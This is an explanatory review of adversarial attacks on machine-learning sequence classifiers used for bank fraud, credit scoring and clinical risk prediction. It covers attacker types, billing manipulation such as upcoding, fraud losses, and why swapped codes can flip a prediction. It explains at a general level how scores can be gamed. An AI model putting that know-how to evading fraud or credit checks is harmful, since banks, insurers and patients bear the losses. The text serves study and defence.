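# Adversarial vulnerability of sequence classifiers for bank transactions and electronic health records

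## How bank transactions and medical records become model inputs

A sequence classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a time-ordered list of records and returns a score, such as the probability that a bank customer will default on a loan or that a patient will develop heart failure. Banks train these models on card payments and transfers, while hospitals and health-software firms train them on diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results. Someone who deliberately changes or adds a few records can shift the score substantially, sometimes enough to reverse the decision based on it. Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023) note in *Designing an attack-defense game* that most research on this weakness concerns images and text. Like text, payment and medical histories are sequences of symbols, but they also include amounts and irregular time gaps, and neighbouring entries may be unrelated.

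### Two histories

An event sequence is one person's records in order of time. Here is an invented one for a bank customer:

| Time | Merchant category code | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:12 | 5411 (grocery shop) | 42.10 |
| 3 March, 18:40 | 6011 (cash machine) | 200.00 |
| 5 March, 12:05 | 5912 (drug store) | 11.75 |
| 9 March, 20:31 | 5812 (restaurant) | 38.00 |

The merchant category code (MCC) gives the merchant's line of business. The customer chooses the merchant, but the card system assigns the code. MCCs are categorical, so arithmetic on them is meaningless; 5912, for example, is no nearer to 5812 than to 6011. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, used these triplets of code, amount and time. Each of their four datasets had between 187 and 409 distinct codes, and the average history ranged from about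 43 to 268 transactions. The open dataset that Zaytsev and colleagues released adds the currency, has about 1,000 merchant categories, and includes only customers with at least 300 transactions.

A patient's history has one more level, because a visit usually produces several diagnoses at once. An invented patient, in the ICD-9 diagnosis codes that much of the research uses:

| Visit | Diagnosis codes |
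|---|---|
| January 2011 | 401.9 (high blood pressure), 272.4 (high blood lipids) |
| August 2012 | 250.00 (type 2 diabetes), 401.9 |
| February 2013 | 585.3 (kidney disease, stage 3), 250.00, 401.9 |

*MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) represents a medical record as V = [v₁, …, v_T]. The order of the visits carries information, but each visit v_t is an unordered collection of codes. Newer models take in far more than diagnoses. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Epic, the American maker of hospital record software, describes one with a vocabulary of 14,704 symbols, or tokens, that covers laboratory tests, medicines, procedures, vital signs, births, deaths and stretches of elapsed time. The drug code for low-dose aspirin takes three tokens, and an average patient's record takes about 1,685.

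### From code to decision

The model first replaces each code with an embedding, a vector of learned numbers stored in a table. In PRAGMA, a model from the digital bank Revolut, code 5411 becomes a vector of 192 numbers in the smallest version and 1,024 in the largest. Training adjusts these vectors to improve the model's predictions, so two codes can end up with similar vectors for reasons that have little to do with the merchants they represent, which is one reason the models are fragile.

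Amounts and times need their own encoding. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) sorts numerical values into percentile buckets and gives each bucket a token, so 42.10 and 42.30 will probably get the same token. It compresses t, the time in seconds between an event and the latest one, to 8·ln(1 + t/8). A day becomes about 74 and a year about 121, so the scale is fine for recent events and coarse for old ones. PRAGMA also adds the embedding of each field's name to the embedding of its value, which lets the model distinguish an amount from a balance.

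The model then combines the list of vectors into one summary vector. A recurrent network, such as a gated recurrent unit (GRU) or the older LSTM, processes the events in order and updates a running summary. At event t it computes h_t = g(h_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t is the new event's vector and learned gates inside g determine how much of the old summary to keep. For the bank customer, the summary is h₄, the state after the restaurant transaction. A convolutional network slides small filters along the sequence, each covering a few neighbouring events, and typically keeps each filter's strongest response. A transformer replaces each event's vector with a weighted mix of all the events' vectors, using weights it computes by comparing those vectors. After several such layers, one vector serves as the summary. PRAGMA does this in two stages, first merging the fields of each event and then the events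 of the history. For the patient, a model can add up the embeddings within each visit, since their order doesn't affect the sum, and then run one of these networks over the visits.

The last layer turns the summary h into a score between 0 and 1, usually with the logistic function: p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where the weights w and the constant b come from training. A person sets the threshold δ that turns the score into a decision. If the bank refuses loans above 0.25 and the customer scores 0.31 for default, the bank rejects the application. In Ye and colleagues' notation, F is the whole computation from codes to score, and the predicted label is 1 when F(V) exceeds δ and 0 otherwise.

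Epic's model instead calculates a patient's score by simulating possible futures. It generates these by predicting the next event, as a language model predicts the next word. To estimate the risk of death, Nagarathnam and colleagues generated 60 continuations of each record and took the share that contained a death within the period. Nine deaths in 60 completed simulations would give a score of 0.15.

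### Counts, sums and trees

Many institutions skip all of this and reduce the history to a table row of aggregates (cash withdrawals in the last 30 days: 1; sum withdrawn: 200.00; drug-store visits: 1), which they feed to gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether withdrawals exceed 500, and outputs a number. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors that remain after the previous ones, and adds their outputs into a score. The row omits the order of events unless an analyst builds a feature for it.

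The chip maker NVIDIA writes in *Build Your Own Transaction Foundation Model for Financial Intelligence* that most production uses of such data still depend on hand-made features and rules. NVIDIA sells hardware to companies that want to replace these methods, but its description matches the baselines in the banks' own papers. Hand-made features can also be combined with a transformer's embeddings. In NVIDIA's demonstration, adding the embeddings to the inputs of XGBoost, a popular boosting program, raised average precision (a summary of how well a model ranks rare cases) by about 42%. The data were 24.4 million synthetic card payments, so the gain may not carry over to a real bank.

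### What the score is about

Writers on the subject often run together tasks that share a data format and little else.

Payment-fraud detection scores a single payment, often while the buyer waits, to determine whether the rightful cardholder made it. Loan-default prediction estimates a customer's risk of default months ahead. Revolut's version predicts whether the borrower will default within the first 12 months. In Zaytsev and colleagues' dataset, 4% of customers defaulted. Insurance-claims fraud detection checks whether the treatment or loss in a claim, or in all the claims of one clinic, took place as billed. It uses medical codes for a financial purpose, and neither Revolut's paper nor Epic's tests it. Clinical risk prediction estimates whether a patient will fall ill, return to hospital or die. Ye and colleagues attacked models for heart failure, kidney disease and dementia.

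Success on one of these tasks is weak evidence of success on another. Ostroukhov and colleagues also tested PRAGMA on detecting money laundering, where it scored 47.1% below the bank's existing system on a measure that favours precision. The existing system uses links between accounts, whereas PRAGMA processes each history separately.

Real default labels are hard to get, so researchers also test attacks on models that predict other things. Of the four datasets Fursov and colleagues use, two have the customer's age group as the target, one has whether the customer leaves the bank, and one has default. Researchers can learn about a network by attacking its age group predictions, but it is hard to think of anyone who would profit from such an attack.

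### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, so that the model's output changes. If the bank customer makes two more drug-store purchases and the default score falls from 0.31 to 0.22, the lengthened history is an adversarial example, and the bank now grants the loan.

This is an evasion attack, because it alters the input to a trained model. A poisoning attack alters the training data. For example, a fraudster who gets a thousand stolen-card payments recorded as "honest" in the bank's archive poisons the next model the bank trains on that archive.

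The stated limit is the edit budget, the largest number of events that the attacker may add, delete or replace. A budget of two allows the two purchases above but no more. Zaytsev and colleagues allowed ten changed transactions per customer and kept each amount within the normal range for its merchant category. Budgets are hard to compare across studies because sequences differ in length. Ten changes alter about 3% of a 300-payment history, while two changes alter two of the invented patient's seven codes.

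A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, as a departing employee with a copy of the model file would. A black-box attacker does not, and the usual example is an applicant who learns only whether the bank said yes or no. But black-box attackers can have different degrees of access. Ye and colleagues' attacker can submit altered records to the target repeatedly and see the exact score each time. In Fursov and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker cannot query the target while planning and instead uses a substitute model trained to imitate it. A fraud ring could build such a substitute by training its own default model on leaked bank records. An attack planned on the substitute transfers if it also works on the target. Fursov and colleagues trained the target on 65% of each dataset and the substitute on the other 35%, which generously assumes that the attacker holds labelled records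 from the same pool of customers as the bank.

Papers throughout this literature measure model quality with ROC AUC and PR-AUC. ROC AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. At 0.8, a random defaulter gets a higher score than a random reliable borrower in eight pairs out of ten. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the model ranks positives below negatives more often than above them. PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold for flagging a case changes. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and recall is the share of positives that the model flags. A random ranking has a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of positives, so about 0.04 on a dataset with 4% defaults.

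ROC AUC and PR-AUC can disagree badly when positives are rare. If ten of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a model might rank 100 honest payments as most suspicious, then all ten frauds, then everything else. Its ROC AUC is 0.99, because each fraud outranks 99% of the honest payments. Its PR-AUC is about 0.05, because an investigator working down the list finds 100 false alarms before the first fraud.

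### Models in use and models in print

Since 2025, payment firms and banks have moved toward what they call foundation models. These are large networks that first learn from unlabelled histories by predicting the next event or filling in hidden ones. The firms then adapt them to fraud, credit and other tasks.

The clearest case of live use in lending is at Nubank, the Brazilian digital bank. Its model nuFormer, which comes from *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025), turns the amount, date and text description of each payment into tokens for a transformer. For a particular task, nuFormer then combines the transformer's output with the bank's older hand-made features. Infobae's *David Vélez, creador del neobanco Nu, será asesor de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that nuFormer already runs in the company's main credit segment in Brazil, with personal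 loans, Mexico and Colombia to follow.

Stripe, which processes online payments for businesses, announced its Payments Foundation Model in 2025 after training it on tens of billions of transactions. Stripe first used the model to detect card testing, in which fraudsters check which stolen cards still work. Stripe reported a 64% rise in its detection rate for attacks on large businesses, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, the page for an interview with a Stripe executive, gives the increase as 59% to 97%. The detection rate doesn't measure how many legitimate payments the model blocked. The Stack, a technology news site, says Stripe is integrating the model across its other products.

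The evidence for Visa comes from two papers. In *TransactionGPT*, Dou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe a transformer trained on billions of payments. *TREASURE* (2025) presents another, which its developers "validated at an industrial scale". This validation does not necessarily mean the model decides on live payments.

Ostroukhov and colleagues trained Revolut's PRAGMA model, in sizes up to a billion parameters, on 24 billion events from 26 million user records. They describe how it would read new events when scoring, but they report results only on stored data, and only as percentages relative to undisclosed baselines. On credit scoring, the largest model beat the bank's own baseline by 130.2% in PR-AUC and by 12.4% in ROC AUC. The press reported the PR-AUC gain as "2.3 times" more precision at spotting defaults. Pplware's *Revolut lança divisão dedicada à investigação em IA para combater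 a fraude* repeats that figure but adds that it comes from first tests with historical data.

Medical models are further from routine use. Delphi-2M, a transformer that Shmatko and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, learns the course of human disease from past diagnoses and remains a research model. Epic trains its Curiosity models on Cosmos, a database of de-identified records from more than 300 million patients. Clinicians already see some products of Cosmos on screen, such as a median length of stay and a feature called Look-Alikes (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, 2025), but these are separate from the Curiosity models. Researchers at organisations in Cosmos have had access to the first Curiosity series since February 2026. On past records, the newer Curiosity-0826-4B reached a ROC AUC of 0.942 for predicting death within 30 days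 of hospital admission. Nagarathnam and colleagues nonetheless write that "several gaps remain before routine clinical use is feasible", and they ask for prospective studies and for checks of the predicted risks at each hospital.

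## Who can alter a record and what a wrong decision costs

An edit budget caps how many events an attacker may change, but the attacker's position determines which events those can be. A card thief can add payments to an account but can't erase last month's groceries. A hospital biller chooses among diagnosis codes, and an intruder with write access to a database can change whatever is in it. Six actors have an obvious motive or opportunity:

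| Actor | What they control | Append or rewrite | What they gain | What they learn from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card thief | Amount, merchant and time of each new payment | Append only | Goods or cash | Approved or declined, and a decline may cost them the card |
| Loan applicant | Their own spending; the income, purpose, amount and term on the form | Append to the payment history; write the form freely | A loan, or a cheaper one | Usually one decision per application |
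| Merchant | Sales and refunds on its own terminal; how it describes its business | Append, including sham sales | Money from sham sales; continued access to card payments | Approvals and declines across many cards |
| Clinician or hospital biller | Diagnosis and procedure codes, notes, recorded times | Add, omit or replace codes before submitting a claim | Higher payment, or cover for a patient's treatment | Approval or denial of many claims, with little explanation |
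| Insurer | The diagnoses it reports to a public payer; its own claims model | Add or withdraw reported codes | Higher public payments, or fewer payouts | Everything about its own model |
| Intruder in a records system | Anything their access covers | Rewrite | Sabotage, extortion or concealment | Nothing, unless they can also run the model |

### Payments and loans

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) splits a payment into three parts, x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩, according to what a card thief knows and controls. The thief controls x_c, which includes the amount, and knows x_k, such as the card number, but can't change it. The thief doesn't know x_u, which includes the card's earlier payments and any totals the bank calculates from them. A thief could in principle push a 30-day total to a chosen value, but only after learning the card's payment history. That takes something like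 malware on the victim's phone or computer, which is much more work than cloning a card.

Someone attacking an image classifier can often try many variants before using one, but each of the thief's trials is a real payment, and a failed one may get the card blocked. Unlike an altered image, however, a fraudulent payment doesn't have to look normal to a person as long as it gets past the automatic checks, because investigators look at only the few payments that the system flags.

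Real thieves may not try very hard to avoid detection. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research in which most fraudsters seemed to ignore the cardholder's habits before their first fraud with a newly stolen card. They also consider labelled fraud data hard for an attacker to get, which would make it harder to carry out attacks that rely on a substitute model, including those Fursov and colleagues ran on customer histories.

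A dishonest merchant has some advantages over a card thief. Some banks' models use features built from the terminal's history as well as the card's. The merchant can pad the terminal's history with small, ordinary-looking sales, while a thief has little control over what other customers buy at the shop. The merchant also sees how banks respond to many different cards.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for attacks on fraud and credit models, separates what loan applicants report about themselves from what others record about them. Applicants can influence the stated income, loan amount, purpose and term, but can't directly edit the credit bureau's records or the lender's internal scores. Enforcing these limits changes the measured success of attacks a great deal, sometimes increasing it. Bank customers can't delete payments from their bank's history either, but they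 can gamble through an account at another bank, so an append-only history can still omit payments that would count against them.

Some applicants forge the supporting documents instead. Cifas, the non-profit that runs Britain's National Fraud Database, recorded 35% fewer "false identity" cases in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (2026), Cifas used intelligence reports to warn of growing concern about synthetic identities and digitally manipulated documents.

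### Medical records

Clinicians and billers can alter a record more freely than anyone on the payment side, because they write it. Several codes often fit the same diagnosis or procedure, and choosing among them is part of their job.

Insurers run the models that screen hospitals' claims, and some also submit diagnosis codes to a payer of their own. In Medicare Advantage, the American programme in which private insurers provide publicly funded cover, mostly to older people, the government pays more for members with costlier recorded conditions. It publishes its payment formula, so an insurer can work out how much an extra code would add. An added diagnosis can raise the payment whether it is false or a real condition that nobody had recorded.

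Researchers studying clinical models most often assume that the attacker is an intruder, usually without saying so. In MedAttacker, Ye and colleagues let the attacker pick a code from any past visit and try alternatives from the same ICD-9 category, keeping whichever changes the model's score most. To do this to a real patient's record, the attacker would need write access to old visits and the model's exact score for every trial. A records clerk might have the access and a customer of an online prediction service might get the scores, but it is hard to name a job that provides both.

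### True records and false records

Suppose the invented bank customer makes two drug-store purchases because he has heard that they help with loan applications. The bank's record of this strategic behaviour is accurate. If his default score then falls from 0.31 to 0.22, the model has made a bad inference from accurate data, because the purchases did not change his ability to repay.

Suppose someone replaces the invented patient's code for kidney disease, 585.3, with the code for a sprained ankle, and the model's estimate of the patient's risk of kidney failure drops. The record is now false, but the lower estimate may still be reasonable given what the record contains. A kidney specialist who saw only that chart would probably lower the estimate too.

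A false record can still expose a fault in the model. If someone changes 401.9 (high blood pressure, type unspecified) to 401.1 (benign high blood pressure) and the model's risk estimate drops sharply, few doctors would lower their own estimate as much. A reasonable test is whether a competent person who saw only the altered record would also have changed their mind. If so, the alteration is ordinary deception, and the attack reveals little about the model. If not, the model is at fault, whether or not the entry is true.

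Some cases are harder to sort into true and false. The card thief's payment really took place, so every field in the entry is true, but the assumption that the cardholder made it is false, and the model's whole task is to detect that. An omission can also mislead, even though every remaining entry is true.

The two sorts of record also need different remedies. An institution can check a claimed income against a payslip, or a diagnosis against a laboratory result. Checking will not catch the drug-store purchases, because they really took place. The bank has to change what the model infers from them, or rely more on behaviour that is expensive to fake.

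### Why medical billing attracts manipulation

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science* in 2019 by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, makes the best-known argument that medicine is a likely place for such attacks. The argument is based on financial incentives. American insurers approve or deny billions of claims a year and increasingly use machine learning to look for fraud. Hospitals and doctors want the highest payment, while insurers want the lowest. Providers already shape their records to influence the decision, so they have a motive to use more advanced methods, and attack algorithms could automate the search for combinations of codes that pay well or avoid rejection. The paper concludes that health care is "a plausible ground zero" for adversarial examples outside the laboratory.

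Their main example is upcoding, which they call rampant. Upcoding means billing for a service that is related to the one performed but more expensive. They also cite research on another practice that puts false statements in the record, in which doctors exaggerate anaesthesia times to increase revenue.

Other cases are harder to judge. The Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to bill code 277.7 (metabolic syndrome) for patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the combination. It recommended billing for the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. The resulting claim contains only accurate codes but omits one that also applies. Finlayson and colleagues accept that this arguably serves the patient as well as the doctor. They also imagine a doctor whose patient badly needs an opioid that the insurer would refuse to cover based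 on its risk model. The doctor could use software to find phrases or billing codes that would guarantee approval.

In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson wrote that billers mostly work by guess-and-check, and that the clinicians he spoke to felt they got no formal feedback on why an insurer had refused a claim. Hospitals still spent up to $99,000 per physician per year on the process, and some were already buying software to optimise it. Guess-and-check billing is a slow black-box attack in which people do the search, and it would be considerably faster if software took over. Finlayson told Axios in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that the existing billing games could count as "proto-adversarial attacks".

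The best reply is *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (Slee, 2019). It distinguishes adversarial examples, which make a model commit an error, from workarounds, which are inputs crafted to make the model correct one. Researchers can tell them apart in a laboratory because they know the right answer. In a hospital, the right answer for an individual patient is often disputed, and then the same edit may be either. Slee argues that treating billing as a security problem, with the doctor as the likely attacker, adopts the insurer's point of view. Insurers also game the system, and he quotes an account that some routinely denied covered services and approved them on appeal, knowing that many patients would never appeal.

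Slee is right about this, but much of the original argument still holds. If doctors and insurers both shape records to suit themselves, there is more manipulation than Finlayson and colleagues described, and the open question is whom it wrongs. A different weakness is their definition of an adversarial attack, which includes any input that someone crafts to influence a model, even one found by guess-and-check. By that definition, adversarial attacks were already common in medicine in 2019, and the prediction that advanced ones will follow still needs separate evidence.

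The dispute also affects the remedy. Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a digital fingerprint, or hash, of clinical data when they are captured, so that investigators can detect later changes. Slee objects that this would block workarounds and reduce doctors to supervised data-entry staff. The objection has some force for images. But a billing code is created when someone types it, so a tactical or false code would get a valid fingerprint, and the method would mainly catch intruders.

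### Has anyone attacked a live model?

People shape records to satisfy automated systems. Besides the billing cases, Slee describes research by the legal scholar Jennifer Raso on welfare caseworkers in Ontario. An automated system had taken over their decisions about benefits, and they learned to enter clients' data so that the system produced the result they thought the client's needs and the law required. The system applied fixed rules rather than a learned model, but the caseworkers, like Finlayson's billers, chose what to enter to get a particular result.

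There is much less evidence that anyone has run an attack algorithm against a live bank or clinical model. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that cutting-edge attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) surveyed attacks on machine learning in general and described the evidence that they occur in the real world as limited. Neither work can show whether this is still true in 2026.

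Research on network intrusion detection, where attackers are skilled and motivated, supports the same conclusion. Many laboratory attacks depend on gradients, which measure how a model's score responds to small changes in its input. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using them. Simple blind changes are more practical. Still, a successful evasion leaves a payment or claim that looks ordinary, and a bank that discovered one would have little reason to publish it. The lack of confirmed cases is better evidence that such attacks are uncommon than that they never happen.

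### What fraud costs

The available loss figures measure fraud of all kinds. Nobody has separated out the part, if any, that comes from attacks on models.

Worldwide losses from card fraud reached $33.41 billion in 2024, according to a Nilson Report figure that Zeng and colleagues cite. In Britain, criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, in 4.06 million cases, or about £315 a case, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). These gross figures include money that banks later recovered. Payment Expert (2026) divides the British total into £703.4 million of unauthorised fraud, mostly on cards, and £576.4 million of authorised fraud, in which criminals trick customers into sending the money themselves.

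Authorised fraud makes up a growing share of fraud losses. In the first half of 2026, authorised losses rose 22% to £316 million while unauthorised losses fell 2% to £343.5 million, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026). This matters for the table of actors because the real customer makes an authorised payment on their usual device, and the criminal influences the record only by persuading the victim.

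Banks also stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, which UK Finance says is 70p in every pound attempted. Models are only part of that defence, but the sum gives an idea of how much money is at risk if detection fails.

This example uses invented detection rates to show the effect of a weaker model. If 0.17% of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, the share in a public card dataset that Zeng and colleagues use, there are 1,700 frauds. A model that detects 80% of them catches 1,360. If thieves learn to evade it and detection falls to 60%, it catches 1,020, so 340 more get through. At £209 each, the average unauthorised loss in Britain in the first half of 2026, those additional frauds cost about £71,000.

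The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) puts fraud at roughly one in 10,000 payments. At that rate, the million payments include 100 frauds, and the same fall in detection lets 20 more through. The bank could restore detection by flagging more payments, but if that meant stopping an extra 0.5% of legitimate ones, it would inconvenience about 5,000 customers to catch those 20 frauds.

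Raff and colleagues offer a way to decide whether such losses justify a model built to resist attacks, which usually makes more ordinary errors. If all errors are equally harmful, the resistant model and an ordinary one do equally well when z = A·p, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of predictions under attack, and z is the accuracy the resistant model gives up. With 95% accuracy and 1% of predictions under attack, the resistant model is better only if it gives up less than 0.95 percentage points. If one prediction in 10,000 is under attack, that limit falls to less than 0.01 percentage points.

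But errors don't all cost the same. A borrower whom the bank approved by mistake may still repay, or a court may make him, whereas a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, then under the same model a bank could accept losing about 0.94 points of accuracy, even at one attack in 10,000. This is only a rough estimate, because the calculation leaves out the cost of training and accuracy is a crude measure when fraud is this rare. The result depends on the cost ratio, which a bank can estimate from its own losses.

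### When the missed case is a patient

Unlike a bank, a hospital has no ledger that records the harm from a wrong decision. Suppose a model warns staff when a patient's risk of heart failure passes a threshold, but altered codes keep one patient's score just below it, so nobody calls the patient in. Whether this does any harm depends on whether a doctor would have noticed the symptoms anyway, whether staff would have acted on the warning, and whether earlier treatment would have helped. Many missed alerts change nothing, but in a few cases the patient reaches hospital weeks later with damage that treatment can't reverse.

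British banks returned £205.7 million to victims of authorised fraud in the first half of 2026, about 65% of what criminals took. A hospital can't make up for a late diagnosis with a similar refund, even though health economists put money values on lost years of life. Cardholders usually dispute payments they didn't make, but a patient doesn't know that an alert should have gone off, so the hospital may never learn of the error.

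Lowering the threshold would catch more of these patients but also produce more false alarms, and staff who see too many false alarms start to ignore them. Deliberate harm of this kind is probably rare. Finlayson thought it possible in theory but unlikely, and compared it to pacemaker hacking, which researchers had known about for more than a decade though few people seemed motivated to try it. Billing manipulation has a much clearer motive, and it can hurt patients unintentionally. A code chosen to get a claim paid may stay in the patient's history, where a clinical model will later treat it as a fact about their health.

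## Why a few changed codes can reverse a prediction

An attacker cannot change a merchant category code slightly, the way they can make every pixel of an image slightly lighter or darker. If a bank customer shops at a drug store instead of a grocery shop, the code changes from 5411 to 5912 and the model looks up a different row of its embedding table. The edit affects only one event out of many, but it moves that event's vector the full distance between the two codes' embeddings.

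### The jump between embeddings

Suppose a model stores 5411 as the vector (0.9, 0.1) and 5912 as (−0.3, 0.6). Swapping one for the other moves the event's vector by √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3, and no merchant corresponds to the points in between. An attacker who follows the gradient of the score may reach one of those points. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) describes this problem for discrete data in general, where methods that follow gradients pass through regions that no real input can occupy. The attacker then has to convert the result back into real codes. Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020) point out in *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* that this conversion can produce a sequence far from the original.

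The size of the jump also makes the gradient less accurate. If an event's vector changes from v to v′, the gradient gives the estimate C(v′) ≈ C(v) + ∇C(v)·(v′ − v) for the new score. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance between v and v′. A step of 0.01 is 130 times shorter than the jump of 1.3, so its error is about 16,900 times smaller. A gradient that accurately predicts the effect of a small step can therefore be far off when one code replaces another.

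Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, attacked a convolutional network with several methods, each allowed to replace up to 20% of the words in a document. Choosing the replacements by gradient alone succeeded on 12.8% of news articles and 9.1% of Yelp reviews. Another method used the gradient only to pick which words to change, then ran the model on candidate replacements to choose among them. It succeeded on 45.4% of the articles and 55.9% of the reviews. The gradient was useful for finding sensitive words but predicted the effect of a particular replacement poorly. Codes pass through the same kind of embedding table as words, so the same probably holds for them.

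Even a tiny change in the amount can give a transaction a different vector. Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues' *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world* (2020) combines the merchant code, transaction type and decile of the amount into one token, such as 4814_1030_3. An extra penny on a payment at the top of its decile changes the token to 4814_1030_4, whose vector is learned separately. Revolut's PRAGMA gives the amount its own token, so the same penny would not change the merchant's vector.

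Appending an event can also change how the model encodes events the attacker did not edit. PRAGMA counts time back from the latest event. If an attacker adds a purchase one day after the customer's last one, the earlier purchase's time value rises from 0 to about 74, more than half the value for a year. The model has learned from many such shifts, because customers make new purchases all the time, but an edit budget of one event understates how much of the input has changed.

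### How two events outweigh forty

A simple additive model shows why a jump in one event's vector can often change the prediction, even in a sequence of 40 events. The model gives each event a weight, adds the weights to a constant of −0.5, and puts the total, called the logit, through the logistic function to get the predicted risk of default. If the weights of a customer's 40 events add up to +1.1, the logit is 0.6 and the predicted risk is 0.65, so a bank with a threshold of 0.5 refuses the loan.

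The customer now makes two purchases with a weight of −0.4 each. The logit falls to −0.2 and the risk to 0.45, and the bank grants the loan.

Neither purchase has to be unusual. Ordinary events move the logit in both directions and largely cancel out, so 40 of them add up to only 1.1. If the weights average near zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, two random events would typically move the logit by about 0.28. The customer's two purchases move it by 0.8 because he chose both to push it the same way.

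### When a long history helps

An obvious remedy is to average the weights instead of adding them. If the logit is −0.5 plus 40 times the average weight, a customer with 40 events gets the same score as before.

| Model | Events before the attack | Risk before | Risk after two additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights | 40 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 40 × average weight | 40 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 40 × average weight | 400 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

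For the customer with 40 events, averaging the event weights instead of summing them makes little difference. For a customer with 400 events and the same average weight, the two added events barely change the averaging model's logit. In general, adding k events of weight w to n events with average weight m changes that logit by 40k(w − m)/(n + k), so the effect shrinks as n grows. A long history protects a customer only if the model gives each event a smaller share as the history gets longer. In the summing model, a customer with 400 events that total +1.1 is as exposed as one with 40 events and the same total.

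Even then, dilution only increases the number of changes needed. The customer with 400 events needs 15 additions of weight −0.4 to get below the threshold, about the same proportion of the history as two in 40.

The two bank datasets in Fursov and colleagues' language-model study have average histories of about nine and ten events, and their medical dataset averages fewer than six, so one edit changes 10% or more of a record of average length. *AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022) attacked an LSTM that predicts the next entry in a computer's event log. Up to five changes completely destroyed its accuracy, but the model uses only ten entries at a time. Such results probably overstate the danger to a model that averages over years of payments. They are more relevant to models that score the last few days, or to new customers with little history.

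Many models don't average over the whole history. In a convolutional network that keeps only each filter's strongest response, a longer history can offer no protection, because one appended event that triggers a stronger response replaces the old maximum whether the history has 40 events or 4,000. The LSTM classifier in Fursov and colleagues' embedding-space study joins the average of its hidden states to their maximum, so a longer history dilutes an added event's effect only in the average. A single event can also change the result of a decision tree on aggregated features, however long the history is. If the tree tests whether withdrawals in the last 30 days exceed 500, earlier events don't count, and one more withdrawal of 310 raises a customer's total from 200 to 510.

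### Recent, rare and accidental signals

Recurrent networks may give recent events more weight. In a simplified network whose summary is h_t = 0.9·h_{t−1} + x_t, the latest event has a weight of 1, an event ten steps earlier has 0.35, and one 40 steps earlier has 0.015. The last two events hold at least 19% of the total weight, however long the history is. This would help an attacker who can only append events, since those are always the most recent. But the fixed factor of 0.9 is an assumption. The gates of a GRU or LSTM can learn to keep old information almost intact, and a classifier that pools all its hidden states depends less on the final one. The effect follows from the equations, but its strength in banks' models remains a conjecture until someone moves the same event to different positions and compares the scores.

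Rare codes are plausibly another weak point. A model adjusts a code's embedding only when the code occurs in training, so the embedding of a code with 25 occurrences is much noisier than that of a code with 10,000. The error is 20 times larger if it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Combined tokens such as 4814_1030_3 make this worse because they split each merchant code by transaction type and amount, leaving fewer examples of each token. But training methods that keep weights small can leave a rare code with too little influence to be useful to an attacker.

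There is better evidence that the embeddings as a whole contribute to the weakness. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained embeddings of categorical features to withstand attack, then passed them to boosted trees and random forests. The trees became more robust even though they weren't adversarially trained themselves, so at least some of the fragility must come from how models represent codes. However, the study used tabular data rather than sequences, and its result doesn't isolate the effect of rare codes.

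A model can also pick up correlations that predict well but are easy to fake. Drug-store purchases might go with reliable repayment in the training data because older customers make more of them. Anyone could then lower their default score by making such purchases. Lei and colleagues found this sort of dependence in text, where adding or deleting a space while rewording a sentence sometimes greatly changed a classifier's output, even though a space has almost nothing to do with whether a review is favourable. Accidental correlations are harder to tell from useful ones in merchant codes, because nobody can read a payment history and know the right answer.

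*Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (2020) provides some indirect evidence on diagnosis codes and security logs. It measured how much an LSTM's output changed when one attribute changed at a time, and found that the most sensitive attributes overlapped with those that attacks selected most often. This shows that attackers exploit the codes the model depends on most, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong to depend on them.

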